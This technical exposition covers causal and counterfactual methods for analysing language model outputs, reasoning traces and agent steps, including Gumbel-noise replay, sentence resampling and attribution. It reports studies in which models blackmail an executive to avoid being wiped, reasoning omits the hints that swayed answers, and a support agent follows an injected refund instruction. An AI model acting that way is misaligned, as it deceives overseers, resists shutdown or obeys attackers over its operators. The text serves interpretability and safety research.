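The 14% follows from the choice of Gumbel noise. Other ways of turning random numbers into tokens give the same interview rates but different counterfactuals. This table shows three possibilities for 100 runs. In all three, there are 70 interviews before the deletion and 60 after it.

| How the random numbers work | Interview both times | Interview becomes rejection | Rejection becomes interview | Rejection both times | Share of interviews lost |
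|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Gumbel noise | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 14% |
| Unrelated numbers for each prompt | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 40% |
| As many changes as possible | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 57% |

Tian and Pearl derived the general limits in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000). If p is the interview rate with the sentence and q is the rate without it, the proportion of runs that change from interview to rejection lies between p − q and the smaller of p and 1 − q. In the example these limits are 0.1 and 0.4, or 14% and 57% of the runs that ended in an interview (dividing by p = 0.7). *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates the result and notes that the limits are sharp, meaning that each value between them is possible under some causal mechanism.

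More runs can't narrow this range. After a million runs of each prompt, the analyst would know both rates almost exactly, and every row of the table would still fit them. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced Gumbel noise into this kind of causal analysis and stressed that such assumptions "cannot be tested by data".

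Somebody who controls the software can look up how it draws tokens. The counterfactual then has a definite answer, but it is a fact about that software, and perhaps the employer shouldn't care about it. Two companies could serve the same model with the same interview rates, and this applicant might keep the recommendation at one company and lose it at the other, only because their programmers wrote different sampling routines. Unless the routine itself is under investigation, reporting the whole range is better.

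The range is more informative when the effect is large. Removing both food bank sentences lowered the interview rate from 70% to 20%, so between 71% and 100% of the interviews depended on them, regardless of the noise. The lower limit exceeds one half whenever the edit more than halves the interview rate. The limits are also uncertain when the rates come from a limited number of runs. In the earlier test of 356 runs per prompt, the estimated fall was between 3 and 17 points. That uncertainty alone means the lower limit could be anywhere between about 4% and 24%.

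### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag argue for Gumbel noise because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. A run should change from outcome i to outcome j only if the edit multiplied the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. In symbols, a run that produced i cannot produce j after the edit if

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after. In the job example, the deletion multiplies the probability of an interview by 0.86 and the probability of a rejection by 1.33. An interview can therefore become a rejection, but a rejection can't become an interview. With only two outcomes, this settles the matter at 14%.

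Suppose four outcomes, A, B, C and D, have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and an edit changes these to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. If the software lays the outcomes along a line in alphabetical order, B occupies the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 before the edit, and C occupies that stretch afterwards, so every run that gave B now gives C. Counterfactual stability rules out this change because the edit left B's probability unchanged and made C less likely. If D comes before C on the line, the same runs give D instead.

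The stability condition doesn't determine a single answer. With Gumbel noise, 77% of the B runs stay at B and 23% change to D. Another mechanism could leave all the B runs at B, move the A runs and a few of the C runs to D, and still satisfy the condition for this edit. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel noise is not the only stable choice. They justify it with a theorem about the psychologist Louis Thurstone's model of human choice, in which each option gets a fixed score plus independent noise from one common distribution. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise makes that model agree with softmax. The theorem is a good reason to use Gumbel noise as a convention, but it doesn't show that a given service draws its tokens that way.

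### What replays of real models found

Replaying the noise in an unchanged model reproduces the original text exactly, apart from numerical variation, so any other difference must come from the change to the model. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of common methods for modifying models. They had GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B continue 500 Wikipedia sentences from their first five words, then replayed the noise in modified versions of the models. The modifications had little to do with most of the sentences, so a precise modification should have left the texts almost unchanged.

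The most precise modification was MEMIT, a method for editing single facts, which made the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. Even so, the edit distance between the original and replayed texts, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, was typically 10% to 15% of their length. Steering the model's internal values and training it to follow instructions changed the text more. In one replay, after instruction training, the text described an Egyptian weightlifter as a squash player.

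The edit was meant to move the Louvre to Rome, but in replays of 75 sentences that placed it in Paris, only 54.6% mentioned Rome and the rest still said Paris. Other details also changed. For example, a sentence that dated the museum to 1308 and credited Bernard le Gendre became one about Pope Hadrian in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that these methods have considerable side effects. The replays show that the modifications affect unrelated text, but edit distance exaggerates the size of this effect, because a tiny shift in the logits can change one word, which can then change the rest of the passage.

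Chatzi and colleagues changed the text instead of the model. In a story by Llama 3 8B, they renamed Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve and regenerated everything after the first sentence with the original sampling noise. Both captains sail in search of the Golden Isle, but Lyra's treasure fades away and she loses everyone she loved, while Maeve is reunited with a lost sailor. With fresh noise, the story departed from the original after only a few words. The researchers also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, and continuations that reused the original noise stayed closer to the original answers than those with fresh noise. This held even with top-k and top-p sampling, which can violate counterfactual stability.

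In another experiment, they had Llama 3 8B invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and reran the model with the same noise. Most of the incomes of people changed from male to female stayed the same or fell, and most of those of people changed from female to male stayed the same or rose. Comparing the original records would not have revealed this, because men and women had the same median income.

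Pairing runs can also help an analyst who only wants the difference between two interview rates. With independent runs, the difference between one answer from each prompt has a variance of 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. With shared Gumbel noise and a one-token recommendation, the variance is 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09, so a fifth as many runs give the same precision. The estimate is valid whatever one believes about counterfactuals, because each prompt still produces answers at its usual rates.

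### When the two texts diverge

Each noise value is tied to a position and a token. If the original answer begins "She has eight years of experience" and the replayed one begins "The applicant has eight years of experience", the fifth word is "of" in the original and "years" in the replay. The noise that favoured "of" in the original now applies where "of" makes no sense. From there on, the stored noise is hardly better than fresh random numbers.

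This matters a great deal when the model gives its reasons before its recommendation. Suppose the reasons take 200 tokens, and the deletion gives each token a 1% chance of changing in the replay. Then 87% of the replays diverge before they reach the recommendation. If the recommendation is effectively a fresh draw after that, the share of interviews that become rejections is roughly

0.87 × 40% + 0.13 × 14% ≈ 37%

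An extra space in the prompt might cause just as much divergence without affecting the interview rate, and it would still turn about 0.87 × 30% = 26% of the interviews into rejections. A replay therefore needs a control edit as much as a comparison of rates does. Without one, the employer might conclude that the volunteer work decided more than a third of the cases, even though an extra space would have changed about a quarter of them.

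### Keeping the meaning instead of the token

Replaying the noise also favours the original token even when that token means something else in the new situation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure played by an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions. The agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The analyst then asks what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal. Replaying the noise makes option 2 more likely, although the original choice was cautious. If the new situation adds a fourth option, there is no stored noise for it.

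Pona and colleagues propose assigning the noise to the meaning of an action. The analyst chooses descriptions that apply in both the original and the new situation, such as "cautious" and "courageous". The method infers the noise from the description of the original action and uses it to work out how likely each description is in the new situation. It then draws an action from those the model might take there, giving more weight to actions that fit the likelier descriptions. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works for hosted models.

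The researchers tested their method on 250 short biographies, using GPT2-XL and a modification that steers the text from men towards women. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with it and in 40% with token replay. In a test on the emotions expressed in online comments, the most likely emotion changed in 2% of cases, compared with 32% with token replay.

These figures show only that the method preserves what it is designed to preserve. If steering the model towards women makes it write about nurses instead of surgeons, holding the profession steady hides that change from an analyst looking for side effects. The method still depends on an assumption about noise. If the employer chooses the recommendation as the description and assumes Gumbel noise at that level, rates of 70% and 60% again give 14%. That figure follows from the rates and the assumption, so the procedure adds no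 evidence about the applicant's run.

### Replay as a writing tool, and the limits of hosted models

Replaying noise can be useful even if one doesn't accept the causal interpretation. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show students a better version of their own work. The method infers the noise that would have led a language model to write a student's text, changes the prompt to ask for a different score, and replays the noise so that the new version resembles the old one. In an ablation with Llama 3.1 8B, replaying the noise raised the similarity of revised summaries to the originals from 0.32 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the summaries matched the requested score almost as well. For longer essays, similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.48, but the match with the requested score fell from 0.61 to 0.40.

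The method multiplies the noise by a small factor, 0.1 for the summaries and 0.05 for the essays. With fresh noise, a factor of 0.1 would be the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.1. The result is therefore close to greedy decoding with a bias towards the student's own words, rather than what the model would have written with the original noise at full strength. McNichols and colleagues describe the Gumbel model as "a modeling choice rather than a discovered structure".

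They replayed noise only in open models and used Anthropic's Claude models through prompts alone. An exact replay requires the noise or the random number generator's state from the original run, and control over how the software applies it when running the edited prompt. Inferring the noise requires the logits for the whole vocabulary at every position. A service that returns only text provides none of this. If it accepts a seed, the user can repeat the request with an edited prompt, but usually can't check whether each position gets the same random numbers as before.

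Using an open model as a stand-in doesn't solve the problem. If the stand-in assigns a low probability to a word in the closed model's answer, the noise inferred for that word must be large, so the replay tends to keep the word whatever the edit does. McNichols and colleagues saw a related problem with student writing, to which their model assigned a low probability until they trained it on similar texts. An employer who uses a hosted model can still sample both prompts, estimate the two interview rates, and calculate the limits from those.

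## Tracing influence through a model's written reasoning

Many models now write pages of reasoning before they answer. The prompt then affects the answer largely through that reasoning, which becomes part of the context. If the model assessing the job application writes that the volunteer work shows commitment, later sentences can build on this remark without drawing on the application again.

An analyst who deletes the volunteer sentence but keeps the recorded reasoning measures only the direct effect on the recommendation. Letting the model write new reasoning gives the total effect, but doesn't show where in the reasoning the change arose. Causal mediation analysis separates the two effects by also combining each prompt with reasoning written under the other. These are invented interview rates for the four combinations:

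| | Reasoning written with the sentence in the prompt | Reasoning written without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | 70% | 62% |
| Sentence deleted | 68% | 60% |

Changing only the prompt lowers the rate by 2 points, and changing only the reasoning lowers it by 8. A method that holds the reasoning fixed would therefore miss most of the sentence's influence. In real data the two effects may not add up to the total, because the same reasoning may affect the answer differently under different prompts.

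### Resampling from every sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) look for the sentences in a model's reasoning that change its answer. They cut off a recorded run just before a sentence and have the model continue to the end 100 times. This is called resampling, and each complete continuation is a rollout. They then do the same from just after the sentence and compare the two sets of final answers.

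Rollouts from before the sentence often begin by making the same point in other words, which reveals little about whether the point matters. The researchers therefore keep only rollouts whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the original. They count two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below the median for all pairs of sentences in the data. The importance of sentence S is then a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

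importance(S) = Σ P(a | S replaced) log [P(a | S replaced) / P(a | S kept)]

The sum runs over the possible final answers a. Suppose 70% of rollouts recommend an interview when the reasoning contains the remark about commitment, and 50% when it says something else there. The importance of the remark is

0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.3) ≈ 0.087

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The score has no sign. A remark that lowered the rate from 50% to 30% would also score 0.087, so the analyst has to look at the rates as well. As in the persona experiments, chance alone keeps the score above zero, here by about 0.01 on average when there are two common answers and 100 rollouts in each batch.

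Bogdan and colleagues studied a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They recorded one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so running 100 rollouts from every sentence would take about 14,400 rollouts per solution. Sentences containing plans or doubts about earlier steps had more influence on the answer than those containing recalled facts or calculations.

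An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gives the highest scores to calculations. Its results can differ from those of resampling, as in a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first works toward 20, counting four binary digits for each 6, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. If the model has to answer at this stage, it will probably say 20, even if it would have corrected the mistake in most runs. The interruption method therefore attributes the correct answer to the calculation that finally produces 19, while resampling attributes it to an earlier decision to check the result if that decision made the calculation almost inevitable.

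The researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how this changed the token probabilities in later sentences. The results correlated with those from resampling at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 when the two sentences were fewer than five apart. The agreement is weak, but blocking attention measures only direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

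### When a deleted idea comes back

A model that loses an idea at one point in its reasoning often writes it again a few sentences later. If the remark about commitment reappears, the interview rate hardly changes and the remark seems unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore measure how hard it is to get rid of an idea:

1. Delete the sentence and generate a new continuation from that point.
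2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If it is similar enough to count as the same idea, generate a new continuation from there.
4. Repeat until the idea no longer appears or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. A revised importance measure uses the same divergence as before, but with rollouts in which the idea stays absent to the end instead of the rollouts without the sentence.

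Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a test scenario in which an AI email assistant at a fictional company learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. They collected 20 runs ending in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, made 100 rollouts per sentence, and had another model classify the outcomes. Under the original measure, all types of sentences looked about equally important. Under the revised one, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out, while statements of self-preservation, such as one that put the assistant's survival above ethics, scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. These statements also disappeared after roughly one to four rounds, sooner than any other type.

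Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are closer to after-the-fact justifications than to causes of the blackmail. The statements' scores are best read as no detectable effect, since chance can produce larger ones. The experiment is good evidence that writing these sentences made little difference in this scenario. It can't rule out a tendency towards self-preservation that the model never put into words, and the researchers don't claim it can.

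The high scores for planning sentences are less informative. A run in which no blackmail plan appears is very unlikely to end in blackmail, so comparing such runs with the others almost guarantees a large divergence. Because the revised measure selects runs by what the model writes after the deletion, it can also mislead in less obvious cases. For example, in a run that never returns to the applicant's commitment, the model may already be leaning towards rejecting her because of a gap in her employment. The rejection would then appear to result from the missing remark rather than the gap.

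### Edits the model would not have written

An analyst can insert a sentence instead of deleting one, for example by adding a doubt about whether the applicant is qualified, and see whether the recommendation changes. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. Their off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from either another model's reasoning or a different run of the same model.

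The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives into runs that were heading for blackmail or for exposing the executive's affair. Off-policy sentences had almost no effect. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The results were similar whether the researchers inserted the sentences at influential or random points.

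The model has no memory of its reasoning apart from the text, so the difference must come from the inserted words and how well they fit what comes before. In one run, a handwritten sentence expressed uncertainty, and the model continued with its plan as if the sentence were not there. In the blackmail scenario, 24% to 28% of off-policy sentences had no immediate effect on the reasoning, compared with 11% of on-policy ones. But similar shares changed the plan immediately, 62% to 65% of off-policy sentences and 67% of on-policy ones, so much of the difference in outcomes probably depends on whether the change lasted. An analyst who inserts a handwritten doubt about the applicant and sees no effect can't conclude that doubts don't affect the model's answers.

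### How a hint can work without a mention

Resampling can also show how information affects an answer when the reasoning never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, running each one 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer and 100 times without the hint. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of runs giving that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these, they picked one run that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

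Macar and colleagues then took the first sentence of the reasoning the model had written with the hint, added it to a prompt without the hint, had the model continue from there 100 times, and counted how often it gave the hinted answer. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added more of the reasoning, with no single sentence responsible. Across all the runs, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions about which facts to recall and when to reconsider.

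The rising curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose runs that ended in the hinted answer. If a model reaches the same wrong answer without a hint, copying longer portions of its reasoning into a fresh run will also make that answer more likely. Comparing the hinted runs with unhinted runs that made the same mistake would show what the hint contributed. The difference in how often "Wait" appears doesn't have this problem, because it comes from all the runs.

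Another of their experiments is close to the job example. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided whether to interview candidates for an IT position. Each résumé appeared under four names, stereotypically those of Black or White men or women. Macar and colleagues chose eight prompts to which the answers varied, with an average interview rate of 46%, and generated 500 runs for each version. They resampled only once from each sentence, but grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the change in the interview rate over each group:

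effect of a group = average of [P(interview | reasoning up to and including the sentence) − P(interview | reasoning before it)]

This measure has a sign, which distinguishes sentences that favour an interview from those that favour rejection. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified strongly favoured rejection. Remarks about skills unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual, also often hurt the candidate. Sentences that favoured an interview appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men. Across groups of sentences, the correlation between a group's effect and the difference in how often it appeared for these candidates was 0.25.

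In a separate regression, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these candidates, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. That percentage may be too high, because a regression also counts sentences that only announce a decision as influences on it. The researchers give the example of "Therefore, the answer is no", which comes before a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own.

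Resampling works only when the answers vary. If the model recommends an interview in every run, every sentence scores zero, even if the model's argument depends entirely on one of them. The results also depend on embeddings, which can rate two sentences as similar because they share a topic, even when one praises the applicant's experience and the other criticises it. The analyst should read some of the pairs that the threshold treats as the same idea.

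### Passing credit back to the prompt

Resampling shows which parts of the reasoning matter, but the employer may also want to know which parts of the application led to that reasoning. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduce CAGE, a method that traces influence back through the reasoning. For one recorded run, it uses any existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depended on every earlier sentence in the prompt or the reasoning. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.

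Suppose the reasoning consists of one remark, which takes 0.8 of its score from the volunteer sentence and 0.2 from the rest of the application. The recommendation takes 0.6 from this remark, 0.1 directly from the volunteer sentence and 0.3 from the rest. The volunteer sentence's total share is then

0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

and the rest of the application gets 0.42. If we counted only the direct scores, the volunteer sentence would get 0.1 out of 0.4, or 25%. For longer reasoning, CAGE adds up the contributions along every path from the prompt to the answer. With the scores arranged in a matrix A, this takes a single calculation, A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

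Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and checked how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE improved the results in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, but its best result was 0.635 on a scale from 0 to 1. CAGE also did better than direct scores in every test that removed the top-scoring prompt sentences and measured how much less likely the original output became.

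The test with irrelevant sentences treats an equal division of credit as correct, which suits a problem in which every number is necessary, but there is no reason to expect equal shares in a job application. Because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, it can't show that a sentence counted against the applicant. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results worse, since positive and negative effects cancel out as they pass through the graph. Like RISE, CAGE makes the shares add up to 1 even when the recommendation hardly depended on any of the sentences.

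Newer methods address some of these problems. *DeltaTrace* (2026) measures how much the answer's log-probability changes when the relevant part of the context is masked, then assigns each token a positive or negative share of that change. When the task was to find a relevant passage hidden in a long text, it identified between 6 and 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace, an earlier method that follows influence through only a limited number of reasoning steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, explains that stopping after a few steps leaves much of the credit with the intermediate reasoning and too little with the image or text that the reasoning came from.

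*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that scores each sentence's effect on every later one. It removes one sentence at a time from the prompt or the recorded reasoning and measures how the log-probabilities of all later sentences change. A linear model then turns these changes into scores. With ten sentences in the application, forty in the reasoning and one for the recommendation, this takes 52 forward passes, including one on the full text. Resampling 100 times from each of the forty reasoning sentences would take 4,000 rollouts.

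To test the method, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked sentences and measured how far the log-probability of a later sentence fell. A larger total drop, in the last three columns, means that the ranking found sentences the model relied on more. These are results for two models on school mathematics problems:

| Model | AttriCoT | Best version of the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* | Best ranking by the model itself |
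|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8 billion parameters | 231 | 196 | 107 |
| Qwen3-8B | 167 | 161 | 67 |

AttriCoT did better than the other method in almost all tests on five datasets and four models, although the two were nearly tied on logic puzzles. The tests somewhat favour AttriCoT because they measure nearly the same thing it does, the drop in log-probability after a removal.

When AttriCoT removes only one sentence at a time, its linear model adds little to leave-one-out. The model has as many unknowns as distinct measurements, so without a penalty each score is the drop caused by removing that sentence. Like leave-one-out, it misses repeated information, which is common in written reasoning. A version that also removes random pairs of sentences took twice as many passes and improved the results only slightly.

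Wei and colleagues also tracked how much each sentence depended on the prompt relative to the earlier reasoning. This dependence was high at the start, fell, and usually rose again in the middle or later part of the output. They suggest that the model goes back to the question to check an answer it has reached, but have not yet tested this explanation.

### Reading the model's stated reasons

The last column of the table suggests that the simplest method, asking a model what influenced it, works poorly. Wei and colleagues had the models rank the sentences behind each step of their own reasoning, and these rankings did far worse than AttriCoT's. When GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did the ranking instead, the score for the Llama model's reasoning rose from 107 to 136, still well below AttriCoT's 231.

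Another shortcut is to read the model's reasoning, but it may omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The best-known such test is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, the acknowledgment rate stayed below 2%.

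Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and a claim that somebody had obtained the answer key without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs with text hints, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relationship with model size.

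These percentages depend heavily on how the test works, and also on how the reasoning is judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice the figure in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the hosted model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the difference. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgment in 54% of cases, while a combination of keyword matching and three other models found it in 97%. The reasoning can mention the professor without admitting that the opinion decided the answer, but keyword matching counts any mention as acknowledgment.

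Another problem is that some models may have switched to the hinted answer by chance, with no influence to acknowledge. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature 0, through a hosted service, and long reasoning can vary between runs even at that setting. Chance switches would distort the results most for hints that rarely change the answer. The hint about the model's own earlier answer changed only 650 of 5,976 answers and had the lowest acknowledgment rate, 35.5%. The hint about the answer key changed 3,232 and had the highest, 79.4%. If 3% of all runs had switched by chance, those runs would make up about 28% of the switches for the first hint and 6% for the second.

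*CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and hints that suggest a wrong answer. Without a list of options, a model is unlikely to give that particular wrong answer by chance.

Users often see only the final answer, which reveals even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An employer who reads only the explanation attached to a recommendation may therefore miss influences that are plain in the reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests disclosure by planting a reason in the model's reasoning, such as an instruction to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name, and then checking whether the model admits what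 influenced it. The paper concludes that the reasoning affects the model's output but that models don't admit this.

### Reasons that matter without telling everything

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that failing to mention a hint doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affected the answer, so it may be incomplete and still describe part of what happened. They used the mediation analysis described above, with a hint in place of the volunteer sentence. With p as the probability of the hinted answer,

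direct effect = p(prompt with hint, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

Each effect is an average over many questions. In three small models, reasoning that never mentioned the professor's opinion still made the hinted answer more likely when the researchers moved that reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The indirect effect was often about as large as the direct one. When the hint was an answer key in the question's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, so the reasoning had less influence on the answer. These results fit the gradual influence that Macar and colleagues found.

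Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled up to 128 answers per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k runs that gave the hinted answer would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs that gave the hinted answer, c is how many of these mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For the professor's opinion, one model reached almost 0.9 with 16 runs, which Zaman and Srivastava take as a sign that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if only 13% of runs mention the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, and someone who reads a single run would still see no mention of it 87% of the time. The model used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and more runs give it more chances to make a mistake.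 However, the score hardly rose for some other hints in the small models, so these errors probably don't explain the whole increase.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a more useful standard that splits faithfulness into three requirements. The reasoning should contain the information that leads to the answer, the prompt should not affect the answer by a route that bypasses the reasoning, and the reasoning should help cause the answer. Reasoning can meet some of these requirements and fail others. In the job example, the model's remarks about experience may cause it to recommend an interview, while the applicant's name determines how favourably it describes that experience. Reading the reasoning would reveal the remarks but not the effect of the name. To detect that effect, the employer has to run the same application under different names, compare the interview rates, and check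 which remarks are more common under each name.

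## Tracing influence through the steps of an agent

If the employer's model could also look up references and email the applicant, it would be an agent. At each step, an agent's model reads the context and chooses an action, such as a search. A tool performs the action and returns an observation, such as the search results. The action and the observation become part of the context for the next step. Written reasoning only changes what the model writes later, but an action can also change what it reads later and what happens in the outside world.

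When an agent causes a bad outcome, the deciding step may come before the one that directly produced it. Shah, whose tool Causal Agent Replay was discussed above with Shapley values, gives the example of a customer support agent. A customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but it followed almost automatically from the decision before it. A developer who wants to prevent such refunds needs to know why the agent made that decision.

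### Redrawing one step at a time

Causal Agent Replay looks for the decisive step by letting the agent choose again:

1. Record the run, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, all messages and all tool results.
2. Pick a step and restore the exact context in which the model took it.
3. Have the same model choose that step again, then let the agent continue to the end.
4. Do this K times and score each outcome, for example by whether the customer got a refund.
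5. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the recorded outcome and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
6. Repeat the procedure for the other steps.

This is the same idea as resampling from a sentence in a model's reasoning, but an agent's surroundings are harder to restore than a text. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, so a rerun doesn't pay out real money. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point out that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services limit how well a rerun matches the original. If the order has been delivered since the recorded run, a live lookup will return a different result, which may change the agent's decision.

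Redrawing also tests only the agent's own choices. To test the influence of the customer's message, the analyst has to edit it, for example by deleting the hidden instruction, and rerun the agent from there. Shah's tool allows such edits, and it can also force a particular action, replace a tool result or switch to another model partway through.

Another test measures how an edit affects only the agent's next decision. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the history of a run fixed, edit what the model sees at one point, and sample its next action several times with and without the edit. They avoid full reruns because these take a lot of computation and can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. In the refund example, their test would measure how often the hidden instruction makes the agent decide on a refund, but not how often the agent reverses that decision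 before paying.

### Which step gets the blame

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. Suppose that 58% of complete runs with this customer's message end in a refund, and that an agent which has decided on a refund still backs out 3% of the time. The order lookup has no influence on the decision. These are the results of redrawing each step of the recorded run:

| Redrawn step | Refund rate in the reruns | Difference from the recorded run |
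|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 58% | 42 points |
| Decide on a refund | 58% | 42 points |
| Call the refund tool | 97% | 3 points |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 points |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, because every rerun that starts at the lookup makes the decision again. Shah therefore proposes a point-of-commitment rule, which attributes the failure to the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Choosing again after that step no longer corrects the run. In this example, that step should be the decision.

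Whether it does depends on the number of reruns. Shah calculates the interval for the difference with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the K results many times to see how much the estimate varies. In the simplest version, the interval excludes zero once at least four reruns avoid the refund. At the step that calls the refund tool, 3% of reruns do, which gives these chances:

| Reruns per step (K) | Rule blames the decision | Rule blames the tool call |
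|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 65% | 35% |
| 300 | 2% | 98% |

The agent behaves the same way in all three rows. More reruns make smaller effects significant, so the step that gets blamed moves towards the last one where the agent had any chance of backing out. Two developers could investigate the same refund with different numbers of reruns and fix different parts of the agent. Shah doesn't discuss this problem.

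One remedy is to decide in advance how large an effect must be to count. If we blame the latest step whose effect is clearly above ten points, more reruns only make us more certain that the decision is to blame. Another remedy is to compare neighbouring rows of the first table. Keeping the lookup leaves the refund rate at 58%, so the lookup contributed nothing. Keeping the decision as well raises the rate to 97%, so the decision contributed 39 points, and the tool call contributed the remaining 3. This uses the same reruns, and the contributions add up to the 42-point difference between an average run and the recorded one.

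### Failures that take two mistakes

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Shah tested the tool on an artificial three-step system that fails this way, in which the third step has no effect. The other two steps both went wrong in the recorded run, and the published figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn.

Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the failure recurs in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of reruns, a difference of 91 points. Redrawing only the second gives 30%, a difference of 70 points. The two differences add up to 161 points, but the total effect is only 91. The point-of-commitment rule assigns all the blame to the second step. Comparing neighbouring steps gives 21 points to the first and 70 to the second. These add up to the correct total of 91, but the split depends on the order of the steps, even though both play the same role.

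Shapley values divide the effect equally between the two steps, so the correct score for each is 0.455. Here, a coalition is the set of steps that the analyst holds at their recorded actions, and its value is the failure rate when the agent redraws all the others. Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for the irrelevant step. The scores added up to 0.909, and the true total is 0.91.

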